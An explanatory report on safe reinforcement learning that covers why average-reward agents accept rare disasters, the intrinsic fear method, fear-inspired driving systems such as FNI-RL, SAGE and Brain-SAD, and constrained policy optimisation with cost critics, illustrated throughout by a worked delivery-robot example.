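# Fear-like signals and risk-sensitive learning for avoiding catastrophic actions

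## Why an agent that maximizes average reward accepts rare disasters

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behavior to raise that score. The usual aim is the highest average score. An agent with this aim can keep causing a rare disaster for as long as it runs, because a sufficiently rare event barely changes the average and because neural networks tend to forget what they learned about events that have dropped out of their training data. Researchers have responded with several ways to make the agent averse to danger or to prevent it from taking dangerous actions. Some of them call the aversion "fear". Here the word means a signal that steers an agent away from situations that tend to precede disaster, and it does not imply feeling. In this report, a catastrophe is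 an outcome that the designers want the agent never or almost never to reach, such as a crash or an irreversible injury.

### How the agent learns

At each step, the agent observes the *state* of its environment (such as a delivery robot's position and battery charge), takes an *action*, and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. Its *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. The agent learns to maximize the *return*, the sum of rewards from the present step onward, because the action with the highest immediate reward can lead to a lower total. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone that relays wireless traffic. Hovering over a crowd of users brings the most immediate reward, but if the battery is low, leaving to recharge may bring more over the whole mission.

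Most methods also shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. Losses are discounted in the same way, so a loss of 1,000 that arrives after 500 steps counts as a loss of about 6.6.

Most environments involve chance, so the same policy produces different returns on different runs. The standard objective is the *expected* return, the average over infinitely many runs. The field comes close to defining goals this way. Murphy quotes the "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximizing the expected sum of one reward signal. This objective has no separate way to forbid an outcome, so a disaster is just one more number in the sum.

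To choose well, the agent needs a forecast of returns. A *value function* gives the expected return from a state, and its close relative Q(s, a) gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Researchers call a learned estimate of either one a *critic*. Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, improves the estimate after every single step. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, lands in state s′, and applies

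Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket holds the difference between what the step now suggests (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old estimate. The learning rate η sets how much of that difference the agent absorbs. It then mostly takes the action with the highest Q, and now and then a random one, so as to keep exploring.

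*Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely when high returns followed them and less likely when low returns did. They use the forecast only as an aid, if at all. Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches, with a policy (the actor) that learns from a critic's estimates.

A small problem fits in a table with one entry per state and action. There are too many possible camera images for a table, so modern agents use *function approximation*, in which a neural network takes the state as input and outputs the values or the action. This lets the agent handle states it has never encountered, but adjusting the network's weights for one state also shifts the estimates for many others. Training data usually come from a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps from which the algorithm draws random batches. Murphy gives two reasons for using one: the agent can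 learn from each step many times, and random batches contain fewer near-duplicates than consecutive steps would. The buffer often holds only the most recent steps.

### The delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels by one of two routes. The short route is worth 10, but on each trip there is a 0.001 chance of a wreck worth −1,000. The long route is worth a sure 8. One trip is one decision, so there is nothing to discount. The short route averages

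0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99

and an agent that maximizes the average takes it every time. The risk of a wreck lowers the short route's average by 1.01 points, while the detour gives up 2. Over 1,000 trips the chance of at least one wreck is 63%, and over 5,000 trips it is above 99%.

The agent is working correctly. If −1,000 is the true harm of a wreck, in the same units as the parcels, and the owner runs a large fleet, then 8.99 is better than 8 and the owner should accept the wrecks. The problem arises when a wreck is a catastrophe in the sense above and the designers chose −1,000 only because they had to enter some number.

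Learning from experience makes matters somewhat worse. There is a 61% chance that 500 practice trips on the short route include no wreck, in which case the robot's estimate for that route is 10. If a wreck does occur, a learning rate of 0.01 takes the estimate from 10 to −0.1, and the robot switches to the long route. But the update rule stores only a running average, so the wreck's effect shrinks as the robot continues to explore. Each safe exploratory trip on the short route closes one hundredth of the remaining gap to 10. After 162 of them, the estimate is back above 8 and the robot prefers the short route again.

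Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, use a nearly identical robot to make a different criticism. The robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where someone permanently destroys the robot on 1% of trips. A detour avoids the crowd but takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, and the detour earns 80. Yet a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually. It completes 99 deliveries on average before then, earning about 8,900 points in total. A robot that always takes the detour passes that total on its 112th trip.

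This example is a weaker argument against maximizing average reward than it first seems, because the mistake is averaging over only one trip. If the return covers all future trips and the discount factor per trip is above roughly 0.92, the lost deliveries weigh enough that an agent maximizing the average also takes the detour. A long horizon fixes the objective when the harm is the agent's own lost earnings, but not when the harm is to someone else, such as a pedestrian.

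In a second example from Baumann and colleagues, the problem persists even over a long horizon. An agent starts with 100 and stakes everything on repeated tosses of a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Its expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after two rounds only one of the four possible sequences leaves the agent ahead, and its typical wealth shrinks by about 5% a round. The average grows because of enormous gains in an ever-smaller share of runs. A standard policy gradient algorithm, which does not compute the expectation exactly, learned less extreme stakes when trained on the game but still finished with less than it started with. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, 2023) states more generally that maximizing expected return can select a policy that almost surely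 ends in catastrophe on any single long run. This matters if one cares about the fate of a single robot rather than the average over a fleet, and there may be only one robot when a catastrophe is irreversible.

### Two obvious repairs

Designers can correct the robot's choice by raising the penalty for a wreck above 1,000, but the penalty needed depends on the chance of a wreck, which they rarely know. In the robot's case, both routes average 8 when the penalty is 1,990, so any larger penalty works. If the true chance of a wreck is 0.0005, the break-even penalty is 3,990. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, show that an accident with probability p and penalty r adds −pr to the expected reward, so to hold accidents to a probability of p the designer needs r to be far larger than 1/p. They consider a p of about one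 in a billion. For the delivery robot, that means a penalty of some 2 billion, learned from an event that occurs once in a billion trips. The accident term then averages −2 with a standard deviation above 60,000, so no realistic number of practice runs is enough to estimate it.

Someone must still choose the numbers in the reward function, and self-driving researchers have often chosen them badly. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) studied ten published reward functions in detail. For nine of them, they could compare the total reward for a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with the total for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total. Knox and colleagues then calculated, for each function, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same (for the delivery robot, the equivalent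 is a wreck on about one trip in 505). Even the most cautious of the nine would favor driving over staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the functions came from a racing video game, so it shouldn't be compared with real driving.

All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error until the agent learned something satisfactory. That process favors lenient penalties because an untrained agent crashes constantly. Under a realistic penalty, its best available policy may be to stay parked, which gives it no experience to learn from. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. This helps the agent learn but doesn't establish what the true value is. Designers can't take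 that value from a driving-safety standard either, because according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), no existing standard defines safety in a form that a reward function could use.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes setting the penalty for a simulated chemical plant by starting at 100 and doubling it until the share of safe runs began to fall. The chosen penalty was severe enough that one very unsafe run could distort the average for all of them. *ROSARL* (2023) reports that too small a penalty leads to unsafe behavior, too large a penalty slows learning, and an expert has to set it again for every environment. It gives a formula for the smallest penalty at which the best policy also minimizes the chance of reaching an unsafe state, and a way to estimate that penalty during training. This removes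 much of the guesswork about the penalty's size, though the designer must still mark which states are unsafe.

Even a penalty of the right size affects the network only through the examples it trains on. Suppose the robot has learned to take the long route. If the buffer holds 10,000 steps, then after another 10,000 steps without a wreck it may contain no examples of one, and training would no longer keep the network's estimate for the short route low. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) argue in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that large negative rewards fail because, once the catastrophic episodes have left the buffer, the updated critic stops discouraging the agent from returning to them. The agent then has to experience the disaster again to relearn to avoid it.

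The second obvious fix is therefore to store the catastrophes and replay them disproportionately often. Lipton and colleagues tried a version of this on simple test problems and found no improvement over the ordinary network. One negative result on toy tasks is too little to rule the idea out, but it suggests that replaying catastrophes alone may not be enough, and that the agent also needs to learn about the states that lead up to them.

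### Five proposals and three disputes

Five positions compete, or in some cases combine, as replies to this problem.

1. Lipton and colleagues train a fear model, a separate classifier that scores how likely a state is to lead to catastrophe soon, and subtract that score from what the agent learns to maximize.
2. A second group of researchers records harm as a cost, apart from reward, and has the agent maximize reward while a cost critic keeps expected harm under a fixed limit.
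3. Others change the average itself, so that the agent maximizes its return over the worst fraction of outcomes (conditional value at risk) instead of over all of them.
4. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes to train advanced AI systems to be risk-averse about money and computing power, so that they would take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, and would likewise prefer modest, reliable pay to a gamble on seizing power.
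5. Advocates of blocking remove dangerous actions from the agent's options; in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the constrained agent never incurs the collision penalty, whereas the ordinary one merely becomes more cautious as the penalty rises.

These approaches differ on three questions. The first is whether an agent can learn what is dangerous from few disasters or none, since each lesson may itself be the harm the designers wanted to prevent. The second is whether the aversion lasts, since an agent that successfully avoids danger stops producing the data it learned from. The third is whether the agent learns to avoid states that lead to harm rather than harmless ones that resemble them. Blocking actions with hand-written rules avoids much of this difficulty, but it assumes that somebody can recognize a dangerous action before the agent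 takes it.

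## Penalizing predicted danger: the intrinsic fear method

The intrinsic fear method gives the agent a warning signal as it approaches a disaster, as well as at the disaster itself. Lipton and colleagues first published it in 2016 and revised it in 2018. It extends the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained with the Q-learning rule, which became known in 2015 for learning to play Atari games. The central idea has outlasted DQN, and driving systems published in 2026 still use a predicted-danger score to penalize, limit or override the agent's actions.

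Before most physical catastrophes, the agent passes through danger states, from which the catastrophe is only a few steps away. For example, a robot has to travel from its charging dock to the top of a staircase before it can fall to the bottom. An agent that recognizes danger states can turn back before any harm occurs, and a single crash supplies many examples of them. The designers only have to recognize a catastrophe after it has happened. They don't need a model of the environment or a set of rules for safe behavior. Because catastrophes are rare, the agent has room to store the states that led up to every one.

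Ordinary reward often pushes an agent toward danger. Lipton and colleagues imagine a robot barber that receives more reward for a closer shave. Each improvement brings the blade nearer to the skin at a steeper angle, and the reward doesn't signal that going just past the best shave will cut the customer.

### How the fear model learns and acts

The agent runs an ordinary DQN with an ordinary replay buffer, but it also keeps a danger buffer and a safe buffer. When an episode ends in catastrophe, the last k states before it go into the danger buffer and the earlier ones into the safe buffer. The number k is called the *fear radius*. If a robot crashes on step 200 and k is 20, the crash yields 20 danger states and 180 safe ones. If it crashes on step 15, all 15 states count as dangerous. A state also counts as safe once the agent has continued for more than k steps without a catastrophe.

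The *fear model* F is a second neural network with the same architecture as the DQN, except that it outputs one number between 0 and 1. After every step, the algorithm trains F on a small batch, half from the danger buffer with the label 1 and half from the safe buffer with the label 0. Without this balancing, a model that output 0 for every state would be right almost all the time.

The score then enters the Q-learning update. With intrinsic fear, the target toward which the agent moves its estimate for action a in state s becomes

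y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where the *fear factor* λ sets how many points of reward a fear score of 1 costs. If the step ends in catastrophe, the target is simply r − λ. The algorithm raises the fear factor in a straight line from 0 to its full value, because Lipton and colleagues found that large fear factors trained more stably that way. With λ = 40 and a ramp of 1,000 steps, a score of 1 costs 10 points at step 250. The ramp also limits the influence of the fear model during the period when it has hardly trained and its scores are arbitrary.

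The penalty depends on the state the agent enters, so it discourages the action that leads there. It also works when the replay buffer contains no crashes. Suppose the agent has avoided a cliff for so long that the Q-network has drifted and begun to overvalue the edge. As the agent moves back toward the edge, it enters states with a high F and loses reward several steps before it would fall. The Q-network can then learn from near misses instead of falls.

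### What the two theorems guarantee

Any change to the reward might teach the agent the wrong behavior, but Theorem 1 bounds the resulting loss in reward. It assumes that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, that the fear model is accurate, and that the best policy under the original reward is in danger states at most a fraction ε of the time. Then the best policy under the penalized reward earns at most λε less per step, on average, than the original best policy.

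With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, the agent gives up at most 0.04 reward per step, out of a maximum of 1. With ε = 0.01 the bound rises to 0.4, and from ε = 0.025 upward it is trivial, since no policy can lose more than 1. The bound holds because the penalty lowers the original best policy's score by at most λε. The policy that is best under the penalty scores at least that high under it, and removing the penalty can only raise its score.

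The theorem is therefore useful only if ε is small, which the designers must know in advance. If the robot barber gives its best shave when it is close to cutting the customer, the best policy spends most of its time in the danger zone and ε is close to 1. The delivery robot has the same problem, because the policy with the highest average reward takes the risky short route on every trip. The theorem is reassuring when good performance doesn't require going near danger, as with a car that has no reason to drive near a cliff.

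Theorem 2 concerns the return an agent loses by using a fear model learned from N samples instead of a perfect one. With high probability, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N. It grows with the fear factor and with the flexibility of the classifier, measured by its VC dimension (roughly, the size of the largest set of examples that the classifier could label in every possible way). The theorem also covers agents that discount the future more steeply than the true problem does. Steeper discounting reduces the damage from errors in the fear model but adds a loss from shortsightedness.

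This result shows a trend but is of little use for calculating specific values. The proof bounds the classifier's error by 3,200 times the VC dimension divided by N, the number of training samples. With a VC dimension of 1,000, the bound doesn't fall below 100% until N exceeds 3.2 million. An appendix adds a term for the change in the agent's behavior between updates, since each new policy visits somewhat different states from those in the training data.

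Both theorems bound lost reward, not the number of catastrophes. Theorem 1's bound is tightest at λ = 0, where it guarantees zero loss because there is no fear penalty. The same inequalities also imply that, with a perfect fear model, the best penalized policy spends no more time in danger states than the original best policy. It can't earn more of the original reward, so if it also spent more time in danger, its penalized reward would be lower than the original policy's. This result applies only once the agent has finished learning, so it doesn't limit the number of catastrophes during learning.

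### The experiments

Lipton and colleagues designed a small game, Adventure Seeker, to provoke the failure they describe. The player stands at a position between 0 and 1 on a hill that rises to the right. Each step moves the player 0.01 left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and earns a reward equal to the new height. The episode ends if the player falls off either end. The solution is to move right when below some threshold position and left when above it.

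A DQN with one hidden layer of 128 units quickly finds a good policy, but with further training it collapses to one that always moves right, and the player keeps falling. With a fear radius of 5, a fear factor of 40 and a ramp of 1,000 steps, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. The penalty in this game is much larger than the reward, because entering a state with a fear score of 1 subtracts 40 points, while a step near the top earns less than 1.

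In Cart-Pole, a standard test, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced, earning 1 point per step. It fails if the pole falls to either side or the cart runs off either edge of the screen. A plain DQN settles into a constant rate of failures. With a short fear radius, results were erratic, as some agents survived for millions of steps and others failed repeatedly. When Lipton and colleagues inspected the bad runs, they found that the fear model gave a nonzero score only in the 5 moves before a failure, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. In the better runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5 well before that. After they set the radius to 20, the agents with intrinsic fear far outperformed the plain DQN.

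The right radius therefore depends on how long the agent needs to recover, which varies with the environment. A radius that is too short covers only states where catastrophe is already unavoidable, so the penalty cannot change the outcome. But if the radius is too long, it also covers states that the best policy needs to visit, which raises ε and therefore the reward the agent may lose.

The Atari tests treated every lost life as a catastrophe, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of only 0.5. In Asteroids, where the agent flies a ship among rocks, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher and lost fewer lives. In Freeway, the agent controls a chicken that earns a point only by crossing a busy road. A DQN that explored at random earned no points in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. The gain is mainly in learning speed, because the agent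 can learn from being hit by a car long before its first successful crossing.

Intrinsic fear was less clearly successful in Seaquest, an underwater shooter in which the agent must surface for oxygen and avoid fish. The agent's reward rose considerably, but it lost lives at about the same rate as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a way of playing in which catastrophes lead to more reward. The method doesn't prevent this, because the fear factor only sets the size of a penalty, and an agent will accept the penalty if it can earn more reward than it loses.

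Lipton and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy on the toy problems, replaying catastrophes more often, but it brought no such gains. This is probably because a replayed crash directly corrects only the value of the final action. Q-learning must then carry the correction back through the steps leading up to the crash, one at a time, using transitions that the buffer may no longer hold. The fear model labels all of those steps at once. However, Lipton and colleagues compared intrinsic fear only with the plain DQN and some standard remedies for forgetting, not with other methods for safe learning.

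### A relative score, not a probability

Lipton and colleagues describe F(s) as the probability that state s leads to a catastrophe within k steps. The half-and-half batches prevent it from being one. Let p be the true probability for state s, and let b be the share of danger states among all the states in the two buffers. A classifier that learns perfectly from balanced batches outputs

F(s) = p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + b(1 − p)]

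Suppose the delivery robot takes its short route on every trip, and the route is a single state with a 0.001 chance of a wreck per trip. Then p and b are both 0.001, and F is 0.5. The route looks the same whether or not a trip ends in a wreck, so the classifier can do no better than chance on a balanced batch, and F would still be 0.5 if the street became a thousand times safer.

The score also depends on how often the agent takes each route. If half of the stored trips used the short route and the rest used a perfectly safe detour, F for the short route would be 0.67. If one trip in ten used the short route, F would be 0.91, and at one in a hundred it would be 0.99, even though the route is equally dangerous in each case. Within one set of buffers, F correctly ranks states by risk, but it doesn't measure how dangerous they are.

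This distortion is part of the reason the method works. The short route is worth 0.99 points more per trip than the detour. If we count only the penalty λF, a fear factor of 2 is enough to make the robot take the detour when F is 0.5. If F were the true probability of 0.001, the fear factor would have to exceed 990, and the designers would again need to know how rare wrecks are before choosing a penalty. Balanced sampling lets a moderate fear factor deter the robot from a rare danger. However, λ no longer represents how bad a catastrophe is, and the robot would avoid the street that is a thousand times safer just as firmly as the dangerous one.

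The distortion also means that Theorem 2 applies less directly to the algorithm. The theorem concerns a classifier whose samples are drawn from the distribution of states the policy visits, but danger states always make up half of each of the algorithm's batches.

### Why the penalty can change the best policy

Reinforcement learning has a well-known way to add guidance without changing the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that a designer may add an extra reward of the form

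γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the *potential* Φ assigns any number to each state, and the best policy stays the best. They also proved that no other added reward is safe in general: without further assumptions about the environment, any other form can make an inferior policy come out on top.

*TACO* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to use tools, explains why the extra rewards cannot change how policies rank. When these rewards are added up with discounting over an episode, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every policy that starts there receives this same constant. The final state must have a potential of zero, a condition stressed in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which also notes that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes during training.

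Fear in this form would have no lasting effect. Suppose Φ = −λF, with λ = 40 and no discounting. The robot would lose 20 points on entering a street with F = 0.5 and regain them on leaving. It would also regain them if it were wrecked there, because the final state has zero potential. Intrinsic fear subtracts λF for every step into a dangerous state and never returns it, so the robot would lose 200 points over ten steps along the same street. This penalty can therefore turn the robot away from a route that the original reward favors.

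The fear penalty can also distort behavior in unintended ways. For example, if an agent is three steps from safety and F = 0.5 in each of the next three states, escaping incurs a total penalty of 1.5λ, while crashing immediately incurs a penalty of λ. The agent is better off crashing unless it expects enough reward after escaping to make up the difference. In Adventure Seeker, the reward for staying on the hill is easily enough, but raising λ to make the agent safer also raises the penalty for escaping.

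A fear signal should leave the best policy unchanged if it is only meant to guide learning, but not if it adds a requirement to the task. *IncentRL* (2026), which penalizes an agent for departing from preferred outcomes, also lets the best policy change, and does so deliberately. For the delivery robot, fear is a requirement, because the best policy under the original reward includes wrecks. In Adventure Seeker, the original reward already favors staying on the hill and the agent merely forgets how, so a potential-based version of fear might be enough. Lipton and colleagues report no test of one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a possible method, in which the potential is the total extra signal the agent can expect from the present state onward. The method was designed for curiosity bonuses, which can also change the best policy.

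### Fear in automated driving

The idea of fear in current driving systems comes from neuroscience, chiefly from work on the amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to threats. These systems forecast danger by simulating the next few moments with a learned model of traffic, whereas the 2016 method of Lipton and colleagues classified states by what had followed them in the past. They also add uncertainty to the fear score, so an unfamiliar scene can raise it even if the car has never crashed in one.

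An early example is fear-neuro-inspired reinforcement learning (FNI-RL), which builds anticipated harm and uncertainty into a car's decisions, according to NTU (2024), the Singapore university that helped develop it. During training, one agent maximizes reward while keeping its total fear under a limit, and an adversary tries to maximize that fear. In experiments, FNI-RL had fewer collisions and traffic violations than other driving programs, and it avoided collisions better than human drivers when another vehicle suddenly cut in. Hu, Mo and colleagues (2025) combine fear with curiosity in a related system, described in *“Feariosity”-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation*. They use the two signals to constrain a ground vehicle's policy and to decide how often it trains on each stored experience, according to how threatening and unfamiliar the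 experience was. They report faster learning and higher success rates in simulation and on real vehicles.

Much the same idea appears in a more elaborate form in SAGE, which Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) present in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*. Several neural networks each predict the next state and the chance of a safety violation. Fear is a weighted average:

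fear = β × predicted risk + (1 − β) × uncertainty

with β between 0 and 1. This score enters training in two ways. As in intrinsic fear, it lowers the value of dangerous actions, but its weight is a multiplier ν that rises automatically when average fear exceeds a target and falls when fear is below it. It also triggers a takeover. When fear passes a threshold, an expert controller drives for a short time, and the agent afterwards imitates the expert, most strongly where its own critic rates the expert's action as much better. The threshold falls when the model has been predicting badly, so the car asks for help sooner in places it doesn't understand.

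For actual violations, SAGE sets the training target to a large negative number. Hu and colleagues derive a penalty large enough to rank every run that ends in a violation below every run that stays safe, provided that a violation is inevitable within a known number of steps once a run has turned unsafe. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, ν is 1 and the violation follows within 10 steps, the formula gives a penalty of about 11.7. But ranking single runs this way doesn't guarantee that the best policy avoids violations. A safe run can be worth up to 100 here, so a policy with a 1-in-1,000 chance of an immediate violation loses at most about 0.11 on average. If its other 999 runs are slightly faster than a cautious driver's, it still earns more on average, which is the same problem as in the delivery robot example.

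Hu and colleagues trained driving agents on 400 scenarios from Waymo's recorded data and tested them on another 100, each in its original form and in a version where other cars behaved more dangerously. In the dangerous versions, a standard actor-critic agent collided in 43.8% of runs, FNI-RL in 29.0% and SAGE in 13.2%. In the original versions, the rates were 21.2%, 12.4% and 8.8%. SAGE also learned from takeovers by an expert, a separately trained driving policy, so its advantage over the other agents combines the effect of fear with the effect of expert guidance. FNI-RL's advantage over the standard agent is clearer evidence that penalizing predicted danger helps, though FNI-RL also trained against an adversary.

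The other tests have a similar mixture. In one, the agent practiced on a first route for 1,000 episodes and then moved to a second. Fear and takeovers jumped after the switch and declined as the agent adapted. Its success rate fell less than its rivals' did, but its new expert had already mastered the second route. In field tests, a small wheeled robot reached its goal in all 20 trials on each of four obstacle courses, while the standard actor-critic agent succeeded in 11 to 13 of 20. On a course where an obstacle kept crossing its path, the robot eventually learned to pass behind the obstacle, whereas the expert stopped. Two rivals that also learned from human guidance reached the goal in 15 to 20 trials per course, so guidance alone probably does not explain the result. But 80 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of almost 4%.

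*Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula for fear but averages it over several imagined steps. The fear score determines which of two policies drives the car. When fear is mild, a long-term policy chooses from a set of candidate actions, favoring those with high expected reward and low expected fear, and is trained toward that choice. When fear is strong, a short-term policy proposes an action, and the system replaces it with the closest action inside a permitted range. That range depends partly on how hard the car must brake to avoid its most threatening neighbor. For example, a car closing at 10 meters per second with 20 meters to spare must brake at 2.5 meters per second squared.

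Rong and colleagues criticize FNI-RL for computing fear from the current state alone, which would give every action in that state the same fear value. Hu and colleagues instead describe FNI-RL as learning a predictive safety signal from a model of traffic. Intrinsic fear lies between these descriptions because its model takes only a state as input but scores the state that the action leads to. Different actions can therefore still receive different penalties.

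Rong and colleagues tested Brain-SAD in simulated intersections and removed its parts one at a time. In the medium-difficulty intersection, the full system ended 97.6% of episodes without a collision, compared with 96.0% without the imagined futures. When the long-term policy drove alone, removing its fear cost lowered success from 97.3% to 93.6%, but removing one more component raised it to 94.9%, so gaps of a point or two may be noise. The largest drop came in the short-term policy, which succeeded in 93.3% of episodes with its full permitted range and 92.0% without the braking requirement. Success fell to 82.0% when the limits on steering and acceleration, which are constants that don't depend on predicted danger, were also removed.

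The comparison with FNI-RL is also closer than it first appears. Each figure covers three rounds of 150 episodes, so in the medium intersection Brain-SAD collided about 11 times in 450 episodes and FNI-RL about 15 times. In the hardest intersection, Brain-SAD collided about 13 times and FNI-RL about 29 times. Brain-SAD also drove faster and closer to other cars than many of its rivals. Rong and colleagues acknowledge that this driving is somewhat aggressive, so a fear signal doesn't necessarily make a driver timid.

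Both new systems share a weakness in how they measure uncertainty. They average the spread that each model predicts for the next state, which shows how noisy the models expect traffic to be. This average leaves out disagreement among the models, the usual sign that a model lacks training data. In a strange scene, all the models could be confident and wrong, and fear would stay low. The combined score is also ambiguous, because the same value can mean a likely collision in a familiar scene or a harmless scene that the models predict badly. Hu and colleagues warn that fear may be miscalibrated when sensors fail or in highly unusual situations, which would delay a takeover or trigger a needless one.

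These driving tests also differ from the problem on which the DQN failed, because hazards appear so often that a standard agent may crash in almost half of its runs and always has fresh examples of danger to learn from. The tests show that a fear signal can reduce collisions when they are frequent, but they don't show how it would perform after a million safe trips.

Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, uses the warning signal as a limit, whereas intrinsic fear uses it as a penalty. The agent gets no second chance: it has one body, which wears out at an unknown rate, and a pain-like signal that rises with the work that causes the wear. In each period it chooses the best-paid mix of tasks whose remembered discomfort stays under a ceiling. In simulations of 2,000 floor layers' knees, this extended the average working life from age 55.2 to 59.6. Without memory of past discomfort,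 the gain was only one year, because the signal faded as soon as the agent switched to other work, and the agent then returned to the harmful task. Memory did not always help. A simulated care robot served 51 months without the signal and 323 with it, but it served 34 months longer still when it had the signal without the memory. Maass prefers a ceiling to a penalty because measured properties of the material determine the ceiling, whereas someone would have to choose the size of the penalty.

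## Keeping harm under a limit: cost critics and safety critics

Maass's ceiling on discomfort is an example of a broader approach in which designers record harm as a separate quantity, the *cost*, and limit it. They decide how many wrecks to tolerate per thousand trips, whereas a penalty would require them to decide how many parcels one wreck is worth. An owner, an insurer or a regulator can debate the limit without seeing the reward function.

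Fixed penalties are also hard to get right by trial and error. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and imposed a cost for leaving a zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot pursued the reward and incurred huge costs, while a penalty of 5 kept costs down but the robot never learned to earn any reward. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, tuned a fixed penalty separately for six simulated tasks, and the best value ranged from 20 in one task to 3,000 in another. Part of that spread presumably reflects the different scales of the rewards, which make a penalty hard to choose because its effect depends on its size relative to everything else in the reward.

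### A price that adjusts itself

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a cost and a limit d added. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected return and J_C is the expected total cost, usually with the same discounting of later steps. Designers can add further costs, each with its own limit.

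To find out how its choices affect J_C, the agent learns a *cost critic*, Q_C(s, a), which estimates the total future cost of taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. The update resembles Q-learning:

Q_C(s, a) ← Q_C(s, a) + η [ c + γ Q_C(s′, a′) − Q_C(s, a) ]

Here c is the cost of the step and a′ is the action that the policy takes next. Q-learning uses the best next action in place of a′, but a cost critic has to predict what the agent will actually do.

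Most algorithms then turn the limit back into a penalty whose size they adjust during training. They maximize the *Lagrangian*

J_R − ν(J_C − d)

in which the *multiplier* ν, which is never negative, is the current price of one unit of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm measures J_C and updates the price:

ν ← max(0, ν + η(J_C − d))

While the agent exceeds the limit, ν rises, which increases the penalty for harm. Once the agent is under the limit, ν falls, and it can reach zero if the agent would stay under the limit without the penalty.

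### A limit for the delivery robot

Suppose the owner of the delivery robot allows an average of at most 0.0005 wrecks per trip. Each wreck has a cost of 1, and the reward stays as it was, so the short route still averages 8.99 and the long route 8. If the robot takes the short route on a fraction q of its trips, it averages 8 + 0.99q in reward and 0.001q in cost. The limit caps q at 0.5. Under the best policy, the robot therefore chooses its route by a fair coin toss before each trip and averages 8.495 in reward.

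An ordinary decision problem always has a best policy that does not choose at random, but in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) the best policy may have to. This is because the agent can earn more reward by mixing a policy that breaks the limit with one that stays below it. For example, it might take twice the permitted risk on half of its trips and no risk on the other half, which keeps its average risk at the limit.

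The best policy therefore takes as much risk as the limit allows. Over 1,000 trips the robot has a 39% chance of at least one wreck, and over 5,000 trips a 92% chance. A fleet that makes a million trips a year will wreck about 500 robots and still be within the limit. That may be sensible for parcels, and the owner has at least chosen the number openly. But a limit on expected cost never forbids an outcome unless d is zero. If every available action carries some small risk, no policy can meet a limit of zero, and ν rises for as long as training continues.

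The updates bring the multiplier ν to the right value even if no one specifies how dangerous the street is. Let ν start at 0 and the learning rate be 20,000. The robot first takes the short route every time, which exceeds the limit by 0.0005, so each update raises ν by 10. After 99 updates ν reaches 990 and the two routes tie, since 8.99 − 0.001 × 990 = 8. One more update makes the long route better. The robot switches, its cost falls to zero, and ν drops by 10, back to 990. From then on ν stays near 990 and the robot switches between the routes, taking each about half the time.

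The multiplier ν of 990 and the penalty of 1,000 already in the reward add up to the break-even penalty of 1,990 from the first section. If the designers had left out the 1,000, ν would have settled at 1,990 and the robot would still have divided its trips equally. Their guess about the harm of a wreck therefore doesn't affect how the robot divides its trips, provided the guess isn't too high. The multiplier also shows what the limit costs the owner, since allowing another 0.0001 wrecks per trip would add 0.099 to average earnings.

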